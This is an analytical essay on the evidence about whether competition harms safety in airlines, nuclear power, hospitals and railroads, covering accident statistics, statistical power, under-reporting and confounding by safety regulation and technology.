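# Why Studies of Competition and Safety Are Hard to Interpret and Transfer

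## What studies of competition and safety measure

Since the late 1970s, economists have tried to find out whether competition makes dangerous industries less safe. Most of their evidence comes from airlines, nuclear reactors and hospitals in the United States, with a little from railways there and elsewhere. In these industries, the strength of competition changed over time or differed from place to place, and there were records of accidents or deaths. People now cite the results in arguments about whether AI developers racing one another will neglect safety.

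Two findings about airlines seem to conflict. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) showed that after Congress removed those controls, the accident rate kept falling along its old trend. Yet *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) had found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. If competition lowers profits, and lower profits go with more accidents, then deregulation should have made flying more dangerous, but apparently it didn't.

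Neither fact isolates the effect of competition on safety. The accident trend reflects everything that changed in those years, including the aircraft as well as deregulation, and accident rates can keep falling even if competition slows the decline. The profit finding doesn't measure competition at all, since an airline can lose money because fuel got expensive or because its managers ran it badly. Rose points out in a footnote that judging deregulation from profits would require knowing how much deregulation changed them, and whether airlines had been providing too much or too little safety beforehand.

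### The causal chain

For competition to cause accidents by way of profits, several things have to happen in order:

competition → profit margins → safety spending → hazard rate → recorded harm

Competition lowers prices, which reduces each firm's profit margin. Managers with less money spend less on maintenance, training and newer equipment. Lower spending raises the hazard rate, meaning the underlying chance of an accident per flight, reactor-year or patient. Weather, terrain and traffic also affect it. Some accidents then occur and are recorded.

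Researchers never observe the hazard rate itself. In Rose's model, the expected number of accidents is the hazard rate times the number of departures, and the actual number varies randomly around that. At a hazard rate of 3 accidents per million departures, roughly the average for large US carriers in the early 1980s, an airline with 100,000 departures a year would average 0.3 accidents a year and have none in about 74% of years. An airline with twice that hazard rate and the same number of departures would still have none in about 55% of years.

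Competition can also affect the hazard rate other than through profits, for instance by crowding the airspace with more flights or bringing in inexperienced firms. Researchers usually observe only part of this process.

| Kind of study | What the researchers observe | What they don't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rates before and after deregulation | A change in the law, then recorded harm | Margins, spending, and the separate effect of other changes |
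| Airline profits and accidents | Margins, then recorded harm | Whether competition moved the margins |
| Maintenance and training records | A change in the law, then safety inputs | Whether the hazard rate moved |
| Reactors sold to competitive firms | A new owner and market prices, then mishaps | Safety spending and the risk of a catastrophe |
| Hospital market concentration | The number and size of rivals, then patient deaths | What the hospitals did differently |

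### Economic regulation and safety regulation

The word "deregulation" is misleading here because economic deregulation removes government control of prices, routes or entry but can leave safety regulation in place. Safety regulation consists of rules, inspections and penalties aimed at hazards, regardless of who sets prices. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, continued to certify and inspect airlines after the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978.

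Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, express the distinction as a formula, S = f(E, B, C). Safety S depends on firms' economic incentives E, government surveillance B, and shared infrastructure C, such as runways and air traffic control. Economic deregulation changes E directly. But if it also brings in many new airlines and the government hires no more inspectors, safety can fall because surveillance has not kept up. Moses and Savage attribute that to a failure of government rather than to deregulation. This seems right for deciding what to fix. It is less clear that the two effects should be separated when predicting what will happen as an industry becomes more competitive, since a government that favors deregulation may also be reluctant to pay for inspectors.

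Safety rules also affect what a study can detect. Where the rules require more than an airline would choose on its own, competitive pressure mainly affects how well the airline complies. A finding of "no effect" may then apply only where minimum standards are enforced. The transport-risk specialist Andrew Evans reviewed railways in several countries and found few relevant studies, and no evidence that restructuring "as carried out" had harmed safety. That qualification matters because the reforms came with particular safety regimes.

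### Measuring competition

The simplest measure of competition is a date, such as 1978, when the United States passed the Airline Deregulation Act. But that date marks a change in the kind of competition as much as in the amount. Before then, airlines couldn't compete on fares, so they competed on service.

Another measure is the number of rivals in a market. This count doesn't reflect their size, so hospital researchers often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each hospital's percentage market share. A higher index means a more concentrated market and, presumably, less competition.

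Three equal hospitals: 33.3² + 33.3² + 33.3² ≈ 3,333  
After two of them merge: 66.7² + 33.3² ≈ 5,556

*What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?* (Gaynor, 2006) reports that the median Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration in US metropolitan hospital markets was 3,028 in 1985 and 3,995 in 2000. The index is a flawed measure of pressure on firms because a hospital with low costs may both attract more patients and offer better care, which raises concentration and quality together even though neither caused the other.

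Studies sometimes also use operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, as a proxy for competitive pressure. It is better understood as a measure of financial health, which competition may or may not have affected.

### Measuring safety

Researchers can measure safety by inputs, such as maintenance and pilot experience, or by outcomes, such as accidents, incidents and deaths. In aviation, an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while an incident is a reported hazard that causes none of these. Deaths are the outcome least likely to be missed, but they are also the rarest.

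Safety inputs and outcomes can move in opposite directions. Moses and Savage describe reports that pilots had become less experienced and airlines were putting off more repairs in the same years that accident rates fell. Danger may have been building up unseen, but it is also possible that the old practices were wasteful or that newer jets needed less work. Rose cites a study by Mark Kennet of 42 jet engines at seven airlines, which found that after deregulation the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down. This is some evidence for the benign explanations, at least for engines.

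The choice of denominator can greatly affect a safety comparison. After 1978, small commuter airlines replaced jets on many minor routes. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, more than three times the 0.38 for major jet airlines. But Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, whose work Rose reviews, noted that the commuter airlines taking over these routes were mostly the larger, safer ones, and that they made fewer stops. They estimated 0.87 deaths per million complete trips for the large commuters and 0.60 for the jets.

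The results also depend on whose safety is counted. Cheaper fares draw some people out of their cars, and driving is much more dangerous than flying, so competition can prevent road deaths that an airline's accident rate doesn't measure. By one estimate, airline deregulation reduced road deaths by about 1,700 a year. Rose thought this relied on an implausibly large shift from driving to flying, but calculated that even a fifth of that shift would save over 300 lives a year, more than the number of US airline passengers killed in any of the preceding ten years.

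### Why theory points both ways

The pessimistic case starts with passengers, who can compare fares and legroom but can't see the chance of a crash. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that an airline cutting back on prevention saves money immediately, while any extra crashes come unpredictably, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, it can keep charging the same fares as its more careful rivals.

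The cost of a crash to the airline limits how far this goes. Savage writes the expected safety cost of a flight as e(S) + (1 − S)D, where S is the chance of avoiding a crash, e(S) is the cost of prevention and D is the damage the airline pays for if it crashes. Even if its passengers noticed nothing, an airline would keep spending on prevention until another dollar saved only a dollar of expected damage. Limited liability lowers this minimum level of spending. Shareholders can't lose more than their stake, so a firm close to bankruptcy, or one whose worst accident would cost far more than the company is worth, will count only part of the damage in D.

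Price competition adds to the problem. Gaynor uses a standard result, the Dorfman-Steiner condition, which can be written as follows:

spending on quality ÷ price = quality elasticity ÷ price elasticity

An elasticity here is the percentage change in demand that follows a 1% change in quality or price (ignoring the minus sign for price). Suppose that a 1% fare cut brings in 2% more passengers and a 1% improvement in quality brings in 0.2% more. A firm then maximizes profit by spending 10% of the fare on quality. If new rivals make passengers twice as sensitive to fares but no more sensitive to quality, that share drops to 5%. If passengers become twice as sensitive to both, it stays at 10%. So theory gives no general answer when firms set their own prices, though if customers can't see the quality, it looks more likely that they would become more sensitive only to fares.

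The prediction changes when the government fixes the price. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, sets the price of hospital treatment, so hospitals can't attract its patients by charging less. As long as the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient, more competition means better quality, because hospitals can compete only on quality. Studies of hospitals with fixed prices are therefore a poor guide to industries where rivals compete on price.

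Concern for reputation is usually expected to discourage firms from cutting corners on safety, because a firm that earns a margin on each future sale risks losing those profits if customers find out. But this incentive depends on the margin, and Gaynor describes work by Rachel Kranton showing that it can fail when firms cut prices to compete for market share. The evidence from airline crashes is limited. In a sample of 13 fatal accidents after deregulation, the airlines involved lost bookings equal to 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, but this estimate was at best marginally statistically significant. Rose warns that a weak reaction is hard to interpret, because passengers may be ignoring safety or may reasonably think they can learn little from one crash about an airline they already trust.

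Accidents can also cost a company money immediately. When US states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. Because a reactor is cheap to run, every day offline costs such an owner a lot of profit. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to avoid outages. Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved management and maintenance as a result. This fits the 10% rise in operating efficiency that Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, which came mainly from fewer and shorter outages. The same incentive could presumably tempt an owner to keep running a reactor that should be shut down, which is why Hausman's argument relies on a regulator with the power to shut it down.

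Even an airline near bankruptcy can have a financial reason to avoid crashes, because other carriers usually buy failing airlines and a crash lowers the price they will pay. Moses and Savage conclude that only data, not theory, can settle how profits affect safety.

### Four research designs

A before-and-after study compares accident rates on either side of a reform, often by projecting the old trend forward. Its estimate of the reform's effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed around that date.

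A panel study with fixed effects follows many firms over many years and compares each one with its own average. This removes the effects of permanent differences between firms, such as a route network full of difficult airports, but not the effects of changes within a firm.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group exposed to a reform with the change in an unexposed group. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold and unsold reactors this way and found that safety improved at the sold ones. The method assumes that safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales.

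An instrumental-variable study relies on a factor that affects safety only by changing competition. Several hospital researchers predict market shares mainly from how far patients live from each hospital, and use these predictions instead of the actual shares because a hospital's own quality may have influenced the latter.

### Wrong answers and answers that don't transfer

A study can be wrong about the industry it covers. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in earlier research on emergency reactor shutdowns, and found that selling the plants had a much smaller and less significant effect than that research had reported. Better data or methods could in principle resolve this dispute about what happened at American reactors.

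A study can also be right and still not apply elsewhere. Hausman cautions that the improvement might not have occurred under weaker safety regulation, or at a plant close to permanent shutdown, whose owner has few future profits to protect. More data from the same well-regulated, profitable reactors would not show what happens in either case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced this problem when *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier, Joosten and colleagues, 2001) drew lessons for it from aviation, railways and the British nuclear industry. Even flawless studies of those industries would not have shown whether American reactor owners respond to competition as airlines do.

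## Counting accidents: how few there are and what incident reports add

Airline accidents are so rare that chance can hide a real change in safety or create the appearance of one. Rose's 1990 study of profits covered 35 large US airlines over 30 years, a much longer record than earlier researchers had used. Even so, the average airline had 1.35 accidents a year and only 0.165 fatal ones, which works out to about 980 accidents in total, about 120 of them fatal.

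### Chance in small counts

The standard model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. It applies when there are many opportunities for an event and each carries a small, independent chance of it. With D departures and a hazard rate of λ, the expected number of accidents μ and the probability P(n) of exactly n accidents are:

μ = D × λ  
P(n) = μⁿ × e^(−μ) ÷ n!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. A count that averages 100 typically differs from that average by about 10, or 10%, while a count that averages 4 typically differs by about 2, or 50%.

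Large US airlines were making well over 5 million flights a year in the mid-1980s. At 3 accidents per million flights, 5 million flights would produce an average of 15 accidents a year. The count would fall between 8 and 23 in about 96% of years, so accidents could double from one year to the next by chance, without any change in the hazard rate. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, argues that the industry-wide rate is still precise enough to be useful. The large swings that lead people to dismiss accident statistics occur mostly at individual airlines.

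World Airlines is an extreme case, with two accidents in 1981–85 and a rate of more than 51 per million departures. The next-highest rate in Rose's sample was 12.5. Those figures imply that World made only about 39,000 flights in five years, and one accident fewer would have halved its rate. An airline with that many flights and an average accident risk would have two or more accidents less than 1% of the time. But nobody picked out World before looking at the records, and among a few dozen airlines, it isn't surprising if one has a record that would be very unlikely for any particular airline.

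Barnett, Abraham and Schimmel (1979), in *Airline Safety*, found that the accident records of US domestic airlines differed less than would be expected by chance alone. They saw no real basis for calling any of these airlines especially safe or dangerous. Among international airlines, they did find differences too large to attribute to chance. A ranking of the US airlines by accident rate would have mostly reflected luck. This doesn't prove that those airlines were equally safe, since a test with so few accidents could miss moderate differences.

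The Poisson model suits accident counts better than death counts, because people on the same plane tend to die together. A crash that kills 200 people is one piece of evidence about an airline's safety, and a study that treats it as 200 pieces will seem far more precise than it is. Bier and colleagues describe a similar problem with railways. In 1994–96 the smallest US railroads had an employee death rate about 30% higher than the larger ones, but that rate reflected a single accident that killed several people.

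Even for accidents, the Poisson model is an assumption that researchers should check. Rose tested whether the variance in her accident data increased in proportion to the mean. A Poisson distribution implies a slope of 1 between their logarithms. She estimated a slope of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.11, so she couldn't reject the model.

### How many accidents a study needs

Suppose a study compares two groups of airlines that make the same number of flights, and one group's hazard rate is r times the other's. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference.

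The calculation is easier with square roots. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever its mean, as long as the mean isn't tiny. The difference between two such square roots therefore has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. To meet both conventions, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. If m is the expected number of accidents in the lower-rate group, then:

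√(r × m) − √m = 2.80 × 0.71  
m = 3.92 ÷ (√r − 1)²

The table converts this into flights, using a rate of 3 accidents per million departures. For fatal accidents it uses 0.6 per million, which is roughly the upper limit implied by Rose's estimate that no more than about one in five accidents is fatal.

| Difference in hazard rate | Accidents needed in the lower-rate group | Flights per group, counting all accidents | Flights per group, counting only fatal accidents |
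|---|---|---|---|
| 100% higher | 23 | 7.7 million | 38 million |
| 50% higher | 78 | 26 million | 130 million |
| 20% higher | 430 | 143 million | 717 million |
| 10% higher | 1,650 | 550 million | 2.75 billion |

A doubling of the accident rate is fairly easy to detect. It takes two groups of 7.7 million flights each, or about three years of US traffic in the mid-1980s. Detecting a 20% difference would take about 57 years of that traffic, or nearly 290 years if the researchers counted only fatal accidents. Yet a 20% rise across the whole industry would mean about three more accidents every year, which does not seem negligible.

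This is the main reason Rose combined fatal and nonfatal accidents. She thought the same process probably produced both, and only the outcomes differed. If so, counting both gives a study at least five times as much data about the same hazard. But if competition made accidents deadlier without making them more frequent, the combined count would not show it.

A before-and-after study can use a long record from before the reform to predict what would have happened without it. Even if researchers knew the old trend exactly, this would only halve the requirement, to 1.96 ÷ (√r − 1)² expected accidents after the reform. Detecting a 20% rise would take 215 expected accidents, or about 14 years of flights. Over the eight years from 1979 to 1986, with roughly 120 accidents expected, such a study would have had 80% power only against a rise of about 27% or more.

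Accident rates kept to their old trend after 1978, which is decent evidence against a large increase in danger but weak evidence against a modest one. For example, Rose found that accident rates in 1987–90 were slightly above the trend, but she didn't have enough data to tell whether this was normal variation or a real increase in risk.

### Records with no accidents

In 1980 the large US airlines had no fatal accidents on their scheduled flights. How much does a clean year show? The Poisson probability of no events is e^(−μ), which equals 5% when μ is almost exactly 3. If the true rate implied more than 3 expected accidents, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. This gives the "rule of three":

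95% upper limit on the hazard rate = 3 ÷ exposure

With no fatal accidents in about 5 million flights, the upper limit on the fatal accident rate is 0.6 per million flights, the same as the ordinary rate in the table above. At that rate, a year without a fatal accident would occur about once every 20 years even if safety did not improve.

Under the rule, an individual airline's record is even less informative. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would have to go ten years without an accident of any kind before its record ruled out a hazard rate above the average of 3 per million. Showing that it was at least twice as safe as average would take 20 accident-free years, and by then it would probably have replaced many of its planes and pilots.

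### What a finding of "no effect" leaves open

Economists before Rose had looked for a link between airline profits and accidents, mostly without success. Devra Golbe's 1986 study, which Rose describes, compared 11 US domestic airlines over 1963–66 and again over 1967–70. The more profitable airlines had, if anything, more accidents, but the relation was not statistically significant.

It would be easy to cite this as evidence that profits don't affect safety. A better way to read such a result is to work out the largest effect that it fails to exclude. At Rose's average of 1.35 accidents per airline per year, 11 airlines would have about 60 accidents in four years. Suppose we split their flights into a more profitable half and a less profitable half, and each half had exactly 30 accidents. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two accident rates would be:

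e^(±1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/30)) = 0.60 to 1.66

So even if both halves had the same number of accidents, the less profitable half could still have had a 66% higher hazard rate. Golbe's airlines may well have had more accidents than this, as accident rates were higher in the 1960s, but with twice as many, the limit would still be 43%. Golbe used a regression, so these figures show only the rough scale of the problem. But Rose later found that a 5-point fall in operating margin went with about 5% more accidents, which is far below either limit.

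One result in Rose's 1990 study should be read the same way. For the six largest airlines, her basic estimate of the effect of operating margin was 0.017, with a standard error of 0.989. In her model, a 10-point fall in margin multiplies the accident rate by e^(−0.1 × coefficient). The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about −1.92 to 1.96, so a 10-point fall could mean anything from 18% fewer accidents to 21% more. The best guess is no effect, but the interval easily includes the 10% increase she estimated for all airlines. Rose couldn't reject the hypothesis that the effect was the same for airlines of every size.

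Dividing the data makes the estimates even less precise. When she estimated the effect separately for the ten years before deregulation and the years after it, the sign stayed the same but the standard errors doubled.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the findings that reach statistical significance. Suppose competition raises the hazard rate by 20%, and a study compares two groups in which the expected numbers of accidents are 23 and 27.6. The study's power is only about 10%. If the first group has its expected 23 accidents, the second needs at least 39 for the difference to be significant, and that would look like a 70% increase. The study will therefore either miss the effect or make it seem more than three times its true size. About one in 20 of its significant results would point the wrong way.

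If researchers and journals prefer significant results, readers will mainly see the exaggerated ones. A larger study will then tend to find a smaller effect, even when nobody made a mistake in the earlier one.

The dispute about US reactors partly fits this pattern. Lei and Tsai's corrections shrank the apparent safety benefit of selling reactors, and when they also left out 2008 and 2009, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. A result that depends on two particular years deserves less confidence than its original significance level suggests. The loss of significance isn't decisive by itself, though, because leaving out years also reduces statistical power.

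Weak studies can also contradict one another even when there is no real difference in what they studied. According to a news release from BYU, a university in Utah, some earlier research found that airline safety improved as profits rose, and other research found that it declined. Madsen, the researcher whose study the release announces, attributes the conflict to fitting a straight line to a relation that isn't straight. That may be right, but small samples could produce opposite results even if the relation were straight.

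### What incident reports add

Accidents are so rare that researchers often study incidents instead. In Rose's data, there were 87 incidents per million departures in 1981–86, against 3 accidents per million in 1980–86. Detecting a 20% difference requires 430 events per group, which would take 143 million flights if researchers count accidents and about 5 million if they count incidents.

Rose used incident reports from 26 airlines, with fixed effects for airline and year. In her basic model, a 5-point fall in operating margin was associated with about 23% more reported incidents at small airlines (those with under 75,000 departures a year) and about 15% more at medium-sized ones. When she added another financial measure, interest coverage, the figure for small airlines rose to about 52%. At the largest airlines, the same fall was associated with about 4% fewer reported incidents.

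These estimates were much more precise than the ones from accidents. In comparable versions of the model, the standard errors were a quarter to a half as large, even though the incident data covered six years instead of 30. Rose could firmly reject the hypothesis that the effect was the same at airlines of every size, which was not possible with the accident data.

The estimates may be less precise than they appear, however, because Poisson standard errors assume that events happen independently, and a campaign to improve reporting would raise many counts at once. Small airlines and the largest airlines also reported more incidents when they had more working capital, which is a sign of better financial health. Rose found these results hard to interpret.

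The strangest result is that international flights had, other things equal, only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as domestic flights, even though they were more dangerous in the accident data. Flights with more accidents are unlikely to have had so few lesser hazards. Rose thought the most likely explanation, at least in part, was that the FAA knew less about what happened outside US airspace and so had more trouble catching airlines that failed to report incidents.

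### Reporting as part of the count

A model of French nuclear plants by Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, gives a simple way to think about this:

reports = z × ρ × E

The number of reports is E × ρ × z, where E is the number of events, ρ is the share that the operator notices, and z is the share of those that it reports. If E falls by 10% and z rises from 50% to 60% while ρ stays the same, the number of reports rises by 8%. Anyone using the reports to measure safety would conclude that the plant had become more dangerous.

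Better detection raises ρ. In the mid-1980s, air traffic control began using software that automatically reported planes flying too close together, and the number of reported near midair collisions seemed to rise for that reason alone. Such reports were alarming the public, and Moses and Savage mention 1987 cover stories in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *Insight* about crashes and "escalating numbers of near midair collisions." Rose's method allows for a change in detection if it affects every airline equally, but not if it mostly affects those that use the busiest airports.

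Fear of punishment lowers the share of incidents that get reported. According to the magazine *Regulation* (1987), airlines involved in near misses were once immune from punitive action, which would have made them less reluctant to report. Granting or removing immunity can therefore change the number of reported near misses without changing how often they happen.

In the French model, tougher penalties for hiding events can raise or lower the number reported. Managers face a cost for each event they report, such as repairs that the regulator then orders, and risk a penalty if inspectors discover an event they hid. When the penalty rises, managers report a larger share of events, but they also take more care, so there are fewer events to report. Raising the cost of reporting reduces the count, because managers both prevent more events and hide more of them.

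Rose addressed the suspicion that reporting explains her results. If airlines in financial trouble reported a smaller share of their incidents, they would seem safer than they are, and low profits would go with fewer reports. At small and medium-sized airlines, she found that lower profits went with more reports, so this kind of under-reporting would mean that the true effect was stronger than her estimate.

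This argument is good but limited. It assumes that troubled airlines report a smaller share of their incidents, but her data also included incidents that the FAA reported itself. If the agency watched struggling airlines more closely, their counts could rise without any change in safety. The argument also doesn't support the result for the largest airlines, where lower profits went with fewer reports, because underreporting could explain that result. A drop in the share of incidents reported from 70% to about 67% would be enough to produce the 4% difference.

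Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that US nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and gave employees less emergency training. If distance makes it easier to hide incidents, the true gap in incidents is probably larger than the recorded one.

### Injury reports on US railroads

Bier and colleagues interviewed American railroad managers, union officials and a Federal Railroad Administration official. Union officials said companies called in workers who reported injuries and questioned them in ways that implied blame. They also said managers' bonuses depended partly on the number of reported injuries. An industry award for the railroad with the fewest injuries may have added to the pressure not to report them.

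Unions have an interest in making such complaints, but some of the managers agreed with them. A safety official at a large railroad said that supervisors sometimes tried to keep an injury off the books, for instance when it was reportable only because of a prescription painkiller. His company had fired two senior officials for such violations in the previous year. The federal official also acknowledged the problem. In 1997 his agency began requiring railroads to adopt policies against harassing workers who report injuries, with fines of up to $5,000.

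One union safety official thought that safety hadn't improved since deregulation in 1980 and that railroads were just reporting less. That seems too strong. The industry's figures showed a 70% fall in the employee injury rate by the late 1990s. For reporting alone to explain this, the share of injuries reported would have had to fall to less than a third of its earlier level. Collisions and derailments, which are harder to hide than minor injuries, also fell sharply. More likely, under-reporting exaggerated a real improvement, though we can't estimate by how much from the interviews.

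Changes in definitions can affect the counts just as much. In 1975 a change in what counted as an employee injury apparently tripled the annual total, which makes it very difficult to compare injury rates before that year with those after deregulation.

### Local monitoring of French reactors

France offers a more systematic test of how scrutiny affects reporting. One company, EDF, owned all 58 reactors, but managers at each plant decided whether to report an event. A 2006 law required each plant to have a local commission that would monitor it and inform the public. These commissions couldn't impose penalties, and their budgets ranged from about €4,000 to €198,000 a year. Bizet and colleagues used data from 234 reactor-years between 2008 and 2015 to study whether plants with better-funded commissions reported more events.

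A simple comparison could mislead, because local governments might spend more on monitoring where they suspect a plant is hiding something. The researchers therefore used errors in the governments' revenue forecasts. When revenue was higher than forecast, commissions tended to get more money two years later, for reasons presumably unrelated to the reactors.

With this method, an extra €1,000 for a commission led to about 0.13 more reports per reactor per year, a 1% rise on the average of about 13 (the paper's conclusion gives €2,000 for the same rise). To find out whether the plants were having more events or only reporting more of them, Bizet and colleagues looked at automatic shutdowns, which nobody can hide because the reactor stops producing electricity. Neither the number of shutdowns nor the amount of production lost to breakdowns and overlong maintenance changed significantly. They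 concluded that monitoring made managers more willing to report but didn't make the plants safer.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on a small count. The data contained about 3,000 reports but only about 190 automatic shutdowns. The estimated effect on shutdowns was a rise of about 0.6% per €1,000, fairly close to the 1% rise in reports, and the study may have had too few shutdowns to distinguish the two effects.

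It also found a significant drop in unplanned uses of safeguard systems, another event that is hard to conceal, but there were only about 50 of them. Taken literally, the estimate implies that another €7,500 a year for the average commission would eliminate them entirely. That looks exaggerated, as one would expect with so few events.

The main result was also sensitive to the method. Without the revenue forecasts, larger budgets went with slightly fewer reports, and the positive effect did not hold when the researchers used the logarithm of the budget. In an early conference abstract, *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, Bizet had reported the opposite, that plants with better-funded commissions reported significantly fewer incidents.

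A later version, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, 2020), draws on records going back to 1978. It again finds that monitoring increases compliance with the reporting rules and has little or no direct effect on safety. If this is right, a closely monitored plant will tend to have more recorded incidents than an equally safe plant that is monitored less.

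## Separating deregulation from changes in safety rules and technology

Even a perfect count of accidents would not show why the count changed. A before-and-after study of deregulation is confounded because it also picks up the effects of the many other changes in US aviation around 1978.

### Extending the old trend

To judge deregulation from accident totals, a researcher needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. In her 1987 paper, Rose took that estimate from the long-term trend. She fitted this equation to the records of large US airlines from 1955 to 1986:

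ln(accident rate) = B₀ + B₁ × year + B₂ × deregulated

The last variable is 1 from 1978 onward and 0 before. Rose estimated B₁ at about −0.064, which means the accident rate fell by roughly 6.4% a year, halving every 11 years. B₂ measures any jump away from the trend after 1978. Its estimate was negative, which would mean a lower accident rate than the trend predicted, but it was not statistically significant. Rose also fitted the trend to 1955–77 alone and used it to forecast later rates. The actual rates were close to the forecast and mostly a little below it.

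"No break in the trend" means only that the effects of everything unusual after 1978 roughly canceled out, so accident totals alone can't show whether deregulation helped or harmed safety. The accident rate fell by 6.4% a year for eight years. If better training and equipment would have cut it by 8% a year without deregulation, then deregulation left the rate about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. If progress would have slowed to 5% a year without deregulation, then deregulation prevented about 11% of accidents.

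The result also depends on where the trend starts. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, fitted a trend to 1960–78 and found that accidents per departure leveled off afterward and were well above the extended trend line by the mid-1990s. Starting in 1960 may explain part of the difference, because the accident rate in his figures fell by only 0.4% a year in the 1950s, but by 5.6% in the 1960s and 8.2% in the 1970s. A trend that leaves out the 1950s is therefore steeper and predicts fewer accidents later. Savage also had ten more years of data. Yet when he ran a regression like Rose's on data through 1996, he found no break, so much the same records could support either conclusion.

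Savage thought the plateau came from stalled safety technology, not deregulation. Airlines still relied on Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and air traffic control had changed little. Deregulation could be responsible only if it had held back new technology, which he considered a stretch. Fuel became cheaper after 1980, which would have given airlines a reason to keep their older jets with or without deregulation.

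### What else changed

Technology was probably the most important of the other changes. Rose attributes the long decline in accidents mainly to jets, radar, better materials, landing aids and flight simulators. Airlines could make some of these gains only once, such as replacing propeller planes with jets, so there is no strong reason to expect that accidents would have kept falling at the same pace.

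It is also unclear whether technology should count as a confounder. Bier and colleagues suggest that competition may have accelerated new technology by giving airlines more reason to be efficient. If so, a study that removes the effect of better aircraft also removes part of the effect of deregulation.

In August 1981, air traffic controllers went on strike illegally, and the government fired them. According to Savage, there were still fewer controllers in 1987 than before the strike, although scheduled departures had risen by 44% since 1978. Having fewer controllers for more flights could have made flying more dangerous for reasons unrelated to fares. But the strike and the recession of the early 1980s may also have delayed the growth in traffic, and therefore any harm from crowded skies.

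Safety inspectors became scarcer too. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the FAA's staff shrank from the early 1970s until 1984. Savage cites a calculation that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. Bier and colleagues report an estimate that by the mid-1980s inspectors were spending more than three-quarters of their time certifying new airlines. If accidents had increased, it would have been hard to tell whether competition or the shortage of inspectors was responsible.

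In 1978, the year of the Airline Deregulation Act, the FAA tightened its safety requirements for commuter airlines' pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1987) reports that commuter passenger deaths fell from 2.65 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 1.27 in 1979–85. Because both changes came in the same year, a simple comparison of the two periods can't separate the effect of deregulation from that of the stricter safety rules.

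The death rate fell mainly at the smaller commuter airlines, which suggests that the new rules caused the decline. Among the 20 largest, the rate barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. It fell from 3.27 to 1.21 among the next 30 and from 13.32 to 4.08 among the rest. Oster and Zorn think the largest airlines had already adopted many of the required practices, so the rules changed the small ones most. But Savage mainly credits the switch from piston engines to turboprops, which made up 23% of the commuter fleet in 1978 and 72% in 1994. He attributes that switch to growing traffic, which deregulation had encouraged.

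Meanwhile, commuter airlines were taking over small routes that large airlines had flown with jets. This could affect the large airlines' accident rate even if no flight became safer or more dangerous. If the routes they gave up were riskier than average, perhaps because small airports had poorer equipment, their accident rate would fall.

Choosing the right baseline for the passengers on those routes is also hard. Oster and Zorn studied 60 routes on which commuters had replaced jets. On 45 of them, the previous operators were regional jet companies known as local service airlines, whose passengers had died at a rate of 0.65 per million boardings in 1970–78, almost the same as the rate for large commuters afterward. But in 1979–85 the local service airlines' own rate was only 0.01. The switch therefore looks harmless when compared with the 1970–78 rate but dangerous when compared with the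 1979–85 rate. Comparing the same years is better in principle, but a rate as low as 0.01 must be due in good part to luck.

### Accidents by cause

Oster and Zorn sorted accidents by cause. If competition made airlines neglect maintenance, accidents caused by equipment failure should have become more common relative to accidents from causes that airlines can't control, such as the weather. Those other accidents serve as a rough control group. The table shows their results for the established jet airlines.

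| Cause | Accidents per million departures, 1970–78 | Accidents per million departures, 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seat belt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private and other non-airline aircraft | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
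| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| Total | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Deregulation could plausibly have increased equipment failures, pilot and ground crew errors, air traffic control problems, and conflicts with other aircraft. The combined rate for these causes fell by 66%, compared with 44% for the remaining causes. If airlines had been skimping on safety on a large scale, we would expect the rate for these causes to have fallen less than the rate for the others.

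Sorting accidents takes judgment, since most have several causes. Official investigators often blamed pilots for responding badly to the weather, but Oster and Zorn usually attributed those accidents to weather. The weather category could therefore include accidents involving less skilled pilots, but it also shrank by 60%.

Unfinished investigations are a bigger problem. Oster and Zorn put nine accidents from 1984 and 1985 under "other" because investigators had not yet published the causes. Their rates imply that the established airlines made about 28 million flights in 1979–85 and had only about a dozen accidents from equipment failure. In the worst case, if all nine were equipment failures at these airlines, the fall in that category would be about 50% instead of 71%, slightly smaller than the fall in the total.

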